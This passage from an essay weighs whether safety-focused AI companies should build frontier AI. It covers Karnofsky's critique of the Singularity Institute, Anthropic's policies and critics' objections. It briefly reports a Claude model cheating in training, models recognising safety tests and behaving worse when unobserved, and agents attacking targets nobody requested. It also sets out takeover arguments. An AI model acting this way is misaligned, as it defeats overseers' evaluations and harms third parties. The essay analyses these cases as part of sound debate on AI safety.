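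He saw several ways this could happen. The proof might contain a mistake, or it might prove something different from what the programmers meant by "safe". The programmers' idea of "safe" might itself be wrong. Or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might show only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers still find errors in their security proofs after decades of practice.

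All of these objections stemmed partly from the lack of what Karnofsky called feedback loops, the chance to try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. He thought complex plans usually fail without them, and here there would be only one trial. Adding more experts doesn't help much, because they can find errors in a theory's reasoning but haven't seen the theory tried.

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would all miss something. The question was fair, because Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate. But Yudkowsky added that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and "no penalty for guessing wrong". That condition grants Karnofsky most of what he wanted, since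 people could then use feedback from their wrong guesses.

Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI might be too hard even for the best and most careful people. He thought not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. This is the institute's old argument from inevitability, which gives a reason to try but doesn't make the people who try any more likely to succeed.

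Today's AI companies get feedback on ordinary failures. They test a model, release it, see how people misuse it and improve the next one. They have no such experience with the case Karnofsky described, a system so powerful that nobody could correct it after the first serious mistake.

Karnofsky thought that "tool AI" offered a safer route. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the answer to a person, as Google Maps suggests a route, whereas an agent carries the action out. He accused the institute of ignoring this distinction and so promoting the more dangerous kind. Yudkowsky answered that tools have hidden dangers too. A person could not check a plan that rested on billions of calculations, and a tool asked for the cheapest way to end a disease might display an accurate prediction that the patient was about to die, which would lead him to kill himself and so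 end the disease. He also noted that most software, from factory robots to trading programs, already acts without human approval. Developers have since built agents that write and run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, so tool AI did not become the normal form of advanced AI that Karnofsky had expected it to be.

### Whether the institute was any good

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could produce a good design. He had read a very large share of its published arguments without finding a clear answer to his main objections. Because the institute wanted to raise awareness of AI risk, he considered this a sign of poor general competence. He also expected such important claims to attract more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific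 views, and he suspected that neither agreed with them.

The institute also did not test its own abilities. It hoped to develop both AI and a theory of Friendliness before anyone else developed AI, yet its published goals were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Karnofsky suggested that it invent something harmless and obviously useful, preferably something it could sell.

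He thought the institute's staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. They referred him to a long series of essays on rationality, mostly by Yudkowsky. He had enjoyed the essays, but pointed out that a person can write well about basketball without being able to play it. Successful businesses or major prizes would have impressed him more. He worried that the belief was doing harm, because it let the institute blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning. He also thought the institute was too inclined to hire, and listen to, people who already shared its assumptions.

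Finally, in 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky saw this as a major failure of hiring or of financial controls, and he found the institute's public explanation inadequate.

The theft is weak evidence about anyone's ability to do mathematics, though it matters more if the same organisation might one day have to keep a dangerous system secure. The shortage of endorsements turned out to mean less than Karnofsky thought. His complaint about hiring and disagreement is the most serious, because a group that can't test its theory in the world depends more on people who will tell it that the theory is wrong.

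He praised the staff's sincere wish to help the world and the high value they placed on being right. But he rejected the argument, common among donors, that even a tiny chance of success would justify supporting the institute, and noted that its own leaders rejected that argument too. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money for other groups, partly because losing donations might push the institute to improve.

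### The institute replies

Before Karnofsky published, Muehlhauser saw a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. In a longer reply that summer, he admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had stolen the money. The institute had won judgments for full repayment and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly.

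He defended the rest, arguing that rationality predicts worldly success only weakly, so a lack of prizes and profits proved little. He said the institute had spent its time on essays and conferences because it first had to find people who cared, and because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and require very rare mathematicians. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it.

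Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky defined the work of a Friendly AI specialist too narrowly. He argued that such a specialist would not be committed to any one design. Someone had to judge questions such as whether tools were safer than agents, and that took years of study. The world needed "experts on This Whole Damn Problem", he wrote, and the institute existed to employ them. He compared them to GiveWell's staff, whose expertise looks unnecessary to donors who have never thought hard about charity.

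Karnofsky answered that this made the institute's position harder. If a group promises only to work out how to give an AI provably safe goals, outsiders can compare it with others in the field, set expectations and see whether it meets them. A group that promises to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means seem best gives outsiders much less to check. Donors then have to rely on the quality of the people, so they should demand more evidence of it. Because the institute was asking for donations, he also compared it with every other organisation that did, and refused to limit the comparison to the few that worked on AI risk.

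His principle matters even more for a company that hopes to reduce risk by doing research, selling products and influencing its rivals all at once. Its managers can excuse a failure at one as necessary for success at another. The company may be right to take on all three, but outsiders need more evidence before they trust it.

### Karnofsky changes his mind about the risk

Four years later Karnofsky said he had been wrong about much of this. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had grown out of GiveWell. He published a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and a much longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

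Karnofsky thought his biggest mistake was how he had interpreted the lack of expert endorsements. He had assumed that any important subject has qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they must have strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and gathered that most of their colleagues had no such arguments. They were uninterested, or reluctant to raise the subject for fear of looking unserious. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case very similar to the institute's. Instead, the book got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that matching an AI's values to people's was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms of the book unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher make the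 argument about tools that he had made.

Advances in the technology also changed his mind. He had expected people to be able to see how an advanced AI reached its answers, but deep learning made that look very difficult. He had also expected tools to be easier to build than agents. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build instead.

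He also softened his view of feedback. He had once thought it necessary for doing good, but reading history persuaded him that people sometimes make a lot of progress by reasoning alone. For example, he said that Bell Labs had achieved a great deal with little competition or accountability, and that simple logic had led the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to conclusions far ahead of his time. He still considered feedback very valuable, and thought that people who worried about AI gave it too little weight.

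Most of this is about whether the institute was right to worry. Karnofsky credited it with improving its operations, but running a charity better doesn't make it capable of building a safe superintelligence. His new reasons also don't answer the thought experiment. Bell Labs could test a transistor and discard it if it failed, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was the obvious place to find expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. If he was right, a government or donor in 2016 had few places to get a second opinion on a builder's safety plan, and the best-informed reviewers would often be the builders' friends, colleagues or former colleagues.

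### From critic to insider

In 2012 Karnofsky told donors to withhold money from an organisation that hoped to build advanced AI, but five years later he helped to fund one in return for a say in how it behaved. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

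The announcement also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He served on OpenAI's board until 2021, by which time the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic.

In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he described his work as designing a framework for spotting early signs of danger from AI. Under the framework, developers would commit in advance to having protections ready by the time the dangers came, or to pausing until the protections were ready. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife is president and his brother-in-law is chief executive. Anthropic did not announce the appointment,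 but Mathews and Goldman reported it the following month. The company confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

Karnofsky then led the rewriting of that policy, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he took "significant responsibility" for moving it away from hard commitments, a change he had urged for about a year. He had come to think that binding promises were harder to get right than he once believed, because AI changes quickly and a company can end up bound to measures that do little for safety. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready in time without a pause that might last years, and he thought it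 would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause while others continued.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies to such complaints that the policy always allowed for revision if rivals did not make similar promises, and that persuading careful companies to stop on their own was never one of his main aims. But he accepts that Anthropic had let people believe otherwise. A LessWrong commenter recalls that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

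His position in 2026 is partly consistent with his position in 2012. He welcomed the new policy's published risk reports and its move towards external review, which could both supply some of the feedback he had found missing at the Singularity Institute. He also credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But he now asks outsiders to accept goals that a company can revise, whereas in 2012 he faulted the institute for not committing to be measured against clear goals.

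It is also harder for them to take his word for it. When he evaluated the Singularity Institute in 2012, he had no stake in its success. He now works for Anthropic and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. His arguments may still be right, but an equally disinterested evaluation of Anthropic would have to come from someone else.

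## The present case: careful companies should be at the frontier

MIRI stopped trying to build a safe superintelligence because its leaders no longer expected anyone to work out how in time. Anthropic's founders admitted much the same ignorance but saw it as a reason to build. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the first full account of its reasoning, the company wrote, "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well," and proposed to find out by building frontier systems and studying them.

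The modern case for safety-founded builders combines four claims: powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does; safety research needs the most capable models; a leading company can change how its rivals behave and which laws governments pass; and careful people should be in the lead when AI becomes truly dangerous. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others, for example by agreeing that safety researchers need frontier models but thinking that enough companies already make them.

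### Experiment in place of a prior solution

After changing his mind in 2002, Yudkowsky would not build AI until he knew how to do so safely. Anthropic's founders doubted that anyone could learn this before building it. They wrote that methods for finding and fixing safety problems "may be extremely hard to plan out in advance", and that people working only from theory could easily prepare for problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. For example, researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck in local minima, poor settings that no small change improves, but did not foresee that slightly altered inputs could make networks fail badly.

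*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay of January 2026, describes a later and stranger example involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in its training environments, some of which made cheating possible. Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting either the problem or the solution from first principles. Amodei thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about these systems turn out to be wrong.

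But experiments can mislead too. Amodei reported in the same essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal state so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Anthropic had warned of something like this in 2023, saying that the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. Its main hope of telling them apart was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations do, which it called "a big, risky bet".

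Anthropic planned for three possibilities. If safety turns out to be easy, existing training methods are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. If safety is difficult but achievable, Anthropic's research might determine whether AI is built safely. If safety is "essentially unsolvable", the company's job is to show this and help stop anyone from building very advanced AI. Planning for all three improves on the Singularity Institute's programme, which had one theory and one chance to apply it. In the last case, though, Anthropic would have to tell its customers and investors that it must not build its next product. Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he currently believes that it can.

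The test of success has also changed. Amodei aims to reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Because this standard is relative, a company can meet it and still get everyone killed.

### Someone will build it anyway

Amodei thinks powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company doesn't build it, he wrote in January 2026, others "will do so nearly as fast". He argues that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, because the rewards are enormous and nobody can make them stop.

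Yudkowsky argued along these lines in 2001, when he expected AI to come within reach of a hacker in a basement. Frontier systems instead need huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can control. Amodei himself favours denying chips to authoritarian countries to delay them by a few years. If export controls can do that, the pace of AI is not entirely beyond political control. He could reply that a blockade needs agreement only among the countries that make the chips, whereas a halt would have to bind every country, including those enforcing it. That is a fair reply, but it makes inevitability a political judgement, which can change quickly.

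Anthropic's position changed during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. It reasoned that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call was genuine. He said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

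Three months later, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him. By November he was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

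Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step of his plan, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The slowdown itself depends on other companies and governments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the same condition in the document the company filed before selling shares. As he reads it, Anthropic also makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If every company reasons this way, they will all continue, even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

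The word "nearly" in Amodei's claim matters a great deal. The prospect that someone will eventually build powerful AI is hardly a reason to help build it this year. Anthropic's argument works only if its rivals are so close that its own work brings the danger forward by very little.

### Why safety researchers want the largest models

In 2023, Anthropic gave several reasons for needing frontier models. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Researchers also need to see how methods and behaviour change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, someone will need to study one to prove it. Renting another company's model would not be enough, because researchers have to alter its training and examine its internal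 workings.

This is probably the best supported of the four claims. The discovery about cheating came from Anthropic's real training environments, which few outsiders could have used. But a reason to have such models isn't necessarily a reason to sell them or to be first, and Anthropic initially kept these separate. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it after publicly available models had come closer to matching it. Anthropic called the choice "a balancing act" because it worried about speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers far behind.

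Safety researchers might also work inside somebody else's company. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with similar access, and wants governments to require every frontier developer to admit them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that research is not enough, because an organisation also has to build the results into real systems quickly. That requires willing managers, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they did not trust its managers.

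### The race to the top

Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 statement, called the statement "awfully unpersuasive" about AI risk. He complained that the company had not discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to go faster. He also complained that it had not explained why other companies would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei has since answered the second complaint at some length.

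Amodei's answer is the race to the top. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it, and when it publishes a detailed analysis of a risk, the public can judge the whole industry better. Anthropic also competes for staff. Many recruits choose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says customers and the media sometimes produce it too.

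A careful company could plausibly lead rivals to copy its safety practices, because talented AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. This should work best for practices that job candidates can see from outside, such as publishing a safety framework. Rivals have much less reason to copy a slow and expensive precaution that nobody outside the company would notice. How much rivals have copied in practice is disputed.

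Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, and he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This drawback therefore grows as the strategy succeeds. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

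A frontier company can also influence the law. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He had favoured such laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding regulation modelled on aviation. Outside testers would test the largest models for the ability to assist cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research, and the government could then block a release.

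Legislators may take proposed rules more seriously from a company that would have to obey them than from a campaign group, though Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows why they should still read the details. Amodei doesn't think setting a good example will be enough. He wrote in January that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of losing control of AI, and that "the only solution is legislation".

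### Holding the lead at the critical moment

The last claim is the closest to the Singularity Institute's old hope that the right people would build advanced AI first. Amodei applies it mainly to countries. He wants chip controls to give democracies a large enough lead over authoritarian states that they can build powerful AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Shared laws and industry standards would restrain the companies within those democracies.

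A similar argument applies to a single company. Suppose a company is nine months ahead when its newest model shows signs of deceiving its developers. It can investigate for six months and still be first. With a lead of one month, it has to choose between ending the investigation early and falling behind. The lead is useful only if it is long enough and the managers are willing to use it up.

The hope of using a lead to gain time for caution conflicts with the claim that others would build the same systems nearly as fast. If they would, joining the race does little harm but also gains little time. If a company can get far enough ahead to delay usefully, its own work has probably made the danger arrive sooner. A company can avoid this conflict if its lead comes from something else, such as laws or chip shortages that hold its rivals back. It can also hope to achieve more by influencing rivals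 than by beating them, which is the argument Amodei now emphasises most.

### Release gradually, or release nothing

In OpenAI's version of the case, which Sam Altman has made since at least 2023, developers should release steadily more capable systems so that people and governments can adapt before the most powerful ones arrive, and so that developers can learn from their mistakes while these are still small. Gradual release supplies some of the feedback that Karnofsky found missing from the Singularity Institute's plan. But it works only while the steps are small and society adapts as fast as the company releases new systems. Each release also brings in money for the next system, which can speed up development and leave people less time to adapt.

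In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should settle the rules, and that the decision about the pace of AI development should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Safe Superintelligence's founders planned to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an approach they called scaling "in peace". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that the company published no research for two years and that its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $32 billion in 2025.

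A company without customers can delay a release without losing sales, but it still has investors. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had bought a substantial stake the month before. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. These investors may be patient, but they presumably expect a return eventually. The plan also gives up the benefits that Anthropic and OpenAI claim for their own approaches, because rivals can't copy precautions they never see and society can't adapt to a system before it is released. By late August, the company was reportedly about to unveil its first model, which would bring its approach closer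 to that of its rivals.

### Two defences of working at Anthropic

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to join Anthropic. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and he also wanted to see how a frontier company operates after years of writing about such companies from a distance.

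He believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic did more good than harm. Frontier companies can do some things better than others can, such as aligning the most advanced models and publishing the results, showing the public alarming behaviour, or turning a large number of AI systems to safety research at the right time. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweighed its contribution to the race. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He added in a footnote that this comparison should account for what Anthropic's staff would do instead, since many of them might still be improving safety at other companies, in government or at non-profits.

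Carlsmith did not think the case for joining depended on this judgement, because one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also considered the argument that safety advocates should work from outside to restrain AI companies, which have strong incentives to resist. He agreed that restraint was extremely important. But most plans for a pause use the time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody also has to do that research.

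His concessions go much further than anything in Amodei's essays. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and said Anthropic itself might play an important part in that outcome. He believed no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knew was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, even though people would struggle to check the systems' work and some of the systems might be working against people. He didn't think medical and economic benefits justified the danger. He thought the only good reason to try to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

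Carlsmith acknowledged that every company can give this reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. One answer is to act as you would like everyone to act, but he argued that this works only if others might reason the same way, and some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does. He therefore did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, though he thought a time might come when it should. He wished he were more confident that it would shut down then, and he distrusted arguments that rely on the company making choices that would badly damage its business.

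One commenter wrote that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another answered that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. His position is consistent if one compares Anthropic only with the likely alternatives, but it offers little reassurance that the company is safe.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the same year, also judges a decision by what it would change. Speaking for himself in a 2025 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that no particular level of ability would make him stop developing AI. If he had good evidence that a very capable system was not trying to do harm, he would see no reason to pause. If a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and work on safety research. If nobody knew whether a dangerous system was hostile, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might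 persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh at it and carry on.

He conceded that this is a difficult political judgement and that he could not name a test result that would settle it in advance. That is reasonable, because a pause that nobody follows may do little good. But uncertain cases are the most likely. In those cases, outsiders would have to trust the company's guess about how everyone else would react, and a company that would lose a lot of money by pausing has a strong incentive to guess that a pause would fail.

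### An illustrative comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of leading, which would lower the risk to 15%. If it joins and someone else leads, the risk is still 20%. The overall risk if it joins is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%.

Joining therefore reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points, before counting the harm from a faster race. If the company's presence speeds up AI development enough to add more than 1.5 points of risk, the world would be safer without the company. Small changes to the assumptions shift this threshold considerably.

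| Assumption | Risk before any harm from extra speed | Extra risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18.5% | 1.5 points |
| The company has only a 10% chance of leading | 19.5% | 0.5 points |
| Its leadership reduces the risk only to 19% | 19.7% | 0.3 points |
| Its example reduces the risk to 19% even when a rival leads | 17.8% | 2.2 points |

People dispute all of these inputs. Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good if people act carefully. If MIRI's leaders are right about present methods, having a careful company in the lead improves nothing. The size of the improvement depends on whether the company knows how to make AI safer and will accept the delay. The last row of the table represents the race to the top, which can make joining worthwhile for a company that never leads. The harm from extra speed is perhaps the hardest to estimate, since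 nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

The example also assumes that somebody will build the technology. Suppose instead that the company's refusal to join would create a 10% chance of an effective international halt, that a halt would reduce the risk to 5%, and that no halt is possible if it joins. Staying out would then give a risk of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20%, which is also 18.5%. On these numbers, joining does not lower the risk, even if the company does not speed up development. Amodei would say that 10% is far too high, but anyone who thinks it is too low has a reason to want the company to stay out, however careful its founders are.

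## The case against trusting a builder because of its safety aims

Critics give four reasons for distrusting safety-founded builders. They often treat these as a single argument, though a person can accept any one and reject the rest. The first is that nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence, whatever their intentions. Some critics add that a safety aim makes a builder more dangerous, because it can excuse almost anything. Others object that a few like-minded people have no right to decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. The most cynical reason is that safety is a label that helps a company sell its products and shape the rules it must follow.

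### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

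An employee who resigned from Anthropic told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months, not the three years given in the headline of Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘Gambling with our lives’*. He left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said. But he described no particular breach, so his resignation is stronger evidence of the pressure at Anthropic than of the company's conduct.

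The replies from his colleagues were more damaging. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He later said he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, went further. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

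Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it did not know how to make powerful systems behave well. Hubinger's statement showed that the person in charge of solving the problem still believed this was true three and a half years later, when the systems were far more capable.

### Nobody knows how to build it safely

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from how companies make AI. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody understands what most of the numbers do, so when a model threatens a journalist or calls itself "MechaHitler", its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. Training also favours AIs that pursue goals, because they do better at many tasks. But developers can't specify which goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals are extremely unlikely to match human values.

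Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence whose goals differ from those of humans would take the resources that people need. He and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, but they compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that will predictably beat a human player even though nobody can predict its moves. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale work on general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

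On this view, advanced AI would kill everyone whether a company devoted to safety or a careless one built it, because both use much the same methods.

Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In the same essay, he complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, objects that nobody can test predictions of doom. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who accept only empirical evidence.

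The complaint about testing is serious. The theory is very hard to correct if good behaviour by today's models doesn't count as evidence against it and the only decisive evidence would arrive too late. But the lack of evidence is partly due to the AI systems themselves. Coxon told Mills that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Good behaviour that results from this awareness is weak evidence for either side.

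Another version of the argument doesn't require human extinction to be likely. Engineers have to show that a bridge will stand before anyone drives over it, even if nobody can prove it will fall. By that standard, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, with no plan to reduce it, is more than enough reason to stop. Builders answer that others would carry on if they stopped. Some critics compare this to excusing a murder because other people were already planning to kill the victim. Defenders reply that if the victim may well die anyway, it matters what taking part would change.

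Hubinger's figure is alarming, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that the builder's aims are irrelevant. If the risk is closer to one in ten than to certainty, a careful builder could still make a difference. Someone who accepts the figure could want a halt or want the most careful company to win.

### Power for the greater good

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, objects to the aims themselves. The day after Coxon resigned, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

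Utilitarians judge an action by the total well-being it produces, and many don't care whether that well-being belongs to people, animals or machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utilitarian values a future full of happy AIs 1,000 times as much as humanity's survival. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is then worth ten times as much as humanity's survival (0.01 × 1,000 = 10). Someone who reasons like this could accept almost any risk to people alive now.

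A company can reach a similar conclusion without believing anything about blissful AIs. If its leaders think that the stakes are enormous and that they are more careful than their rivals, they may conclude that everyone is safer if they lead. Money, chips, political influence and looser safety rules can then all look like benefits to humanity, because they help the company lead. Each step is plausible, but the reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Unlike managers who knowingly break a promise for money, these leaders could believe they were doing their duty. Coxon described something similar when he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead.

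But there is little evidence about what people at these companies believe. Nolan reports that many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement whose followers look for the most effective ways to help others. Utilitarian ideas are common in the movement, but that hardly shows its members would replace humanity with happy machines, or that Anthropic would let them. People who want to win for profit or national glory also have excuses for taking risks. To show that safety aims make things worse, Hendrycks would need evidence that builders with those aims take greater risks than other builders.

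A safety aim also gives a company's staff a standard to hold it to. Hubinger and one other serving Anthropic employee publicly agreed with Coxon, which would have been harder at a company that had never called the technology dangerous. But their agreement did not stop the company, and Hubinger stayed.

### No mandate

Skill and good intentions do not remove a builder's need for consent. Even if Anthropic knew how to build a safe superintelligence and wanted no power for itself, it would still be making a decision for eight billion people who had not asked it to.

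In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count and whose values AI should follow. They wanted a public debate on these questions, and on whether anyone should try to build advanced AI at all. Bill Hibbard's case against the Singularity Institute twenty years earlier was similar, as is Coxon's complaint about private companies.

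Anthropic may be right about which risks to prioritise, but the people harmed through misuse of its models had no say in that choice. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the institute, which is a research group critical of the industry. She said that Anthropic had focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and thought it had neglected harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have tried to use Claude for fraud and malware, and somebody recently used it to steal Mexican government data.

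People who don't expect AI to cause extinction can make this argument too. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than that AI will kill everyone. If he is right, who controls the technology matters more than whether they worry about extinction.

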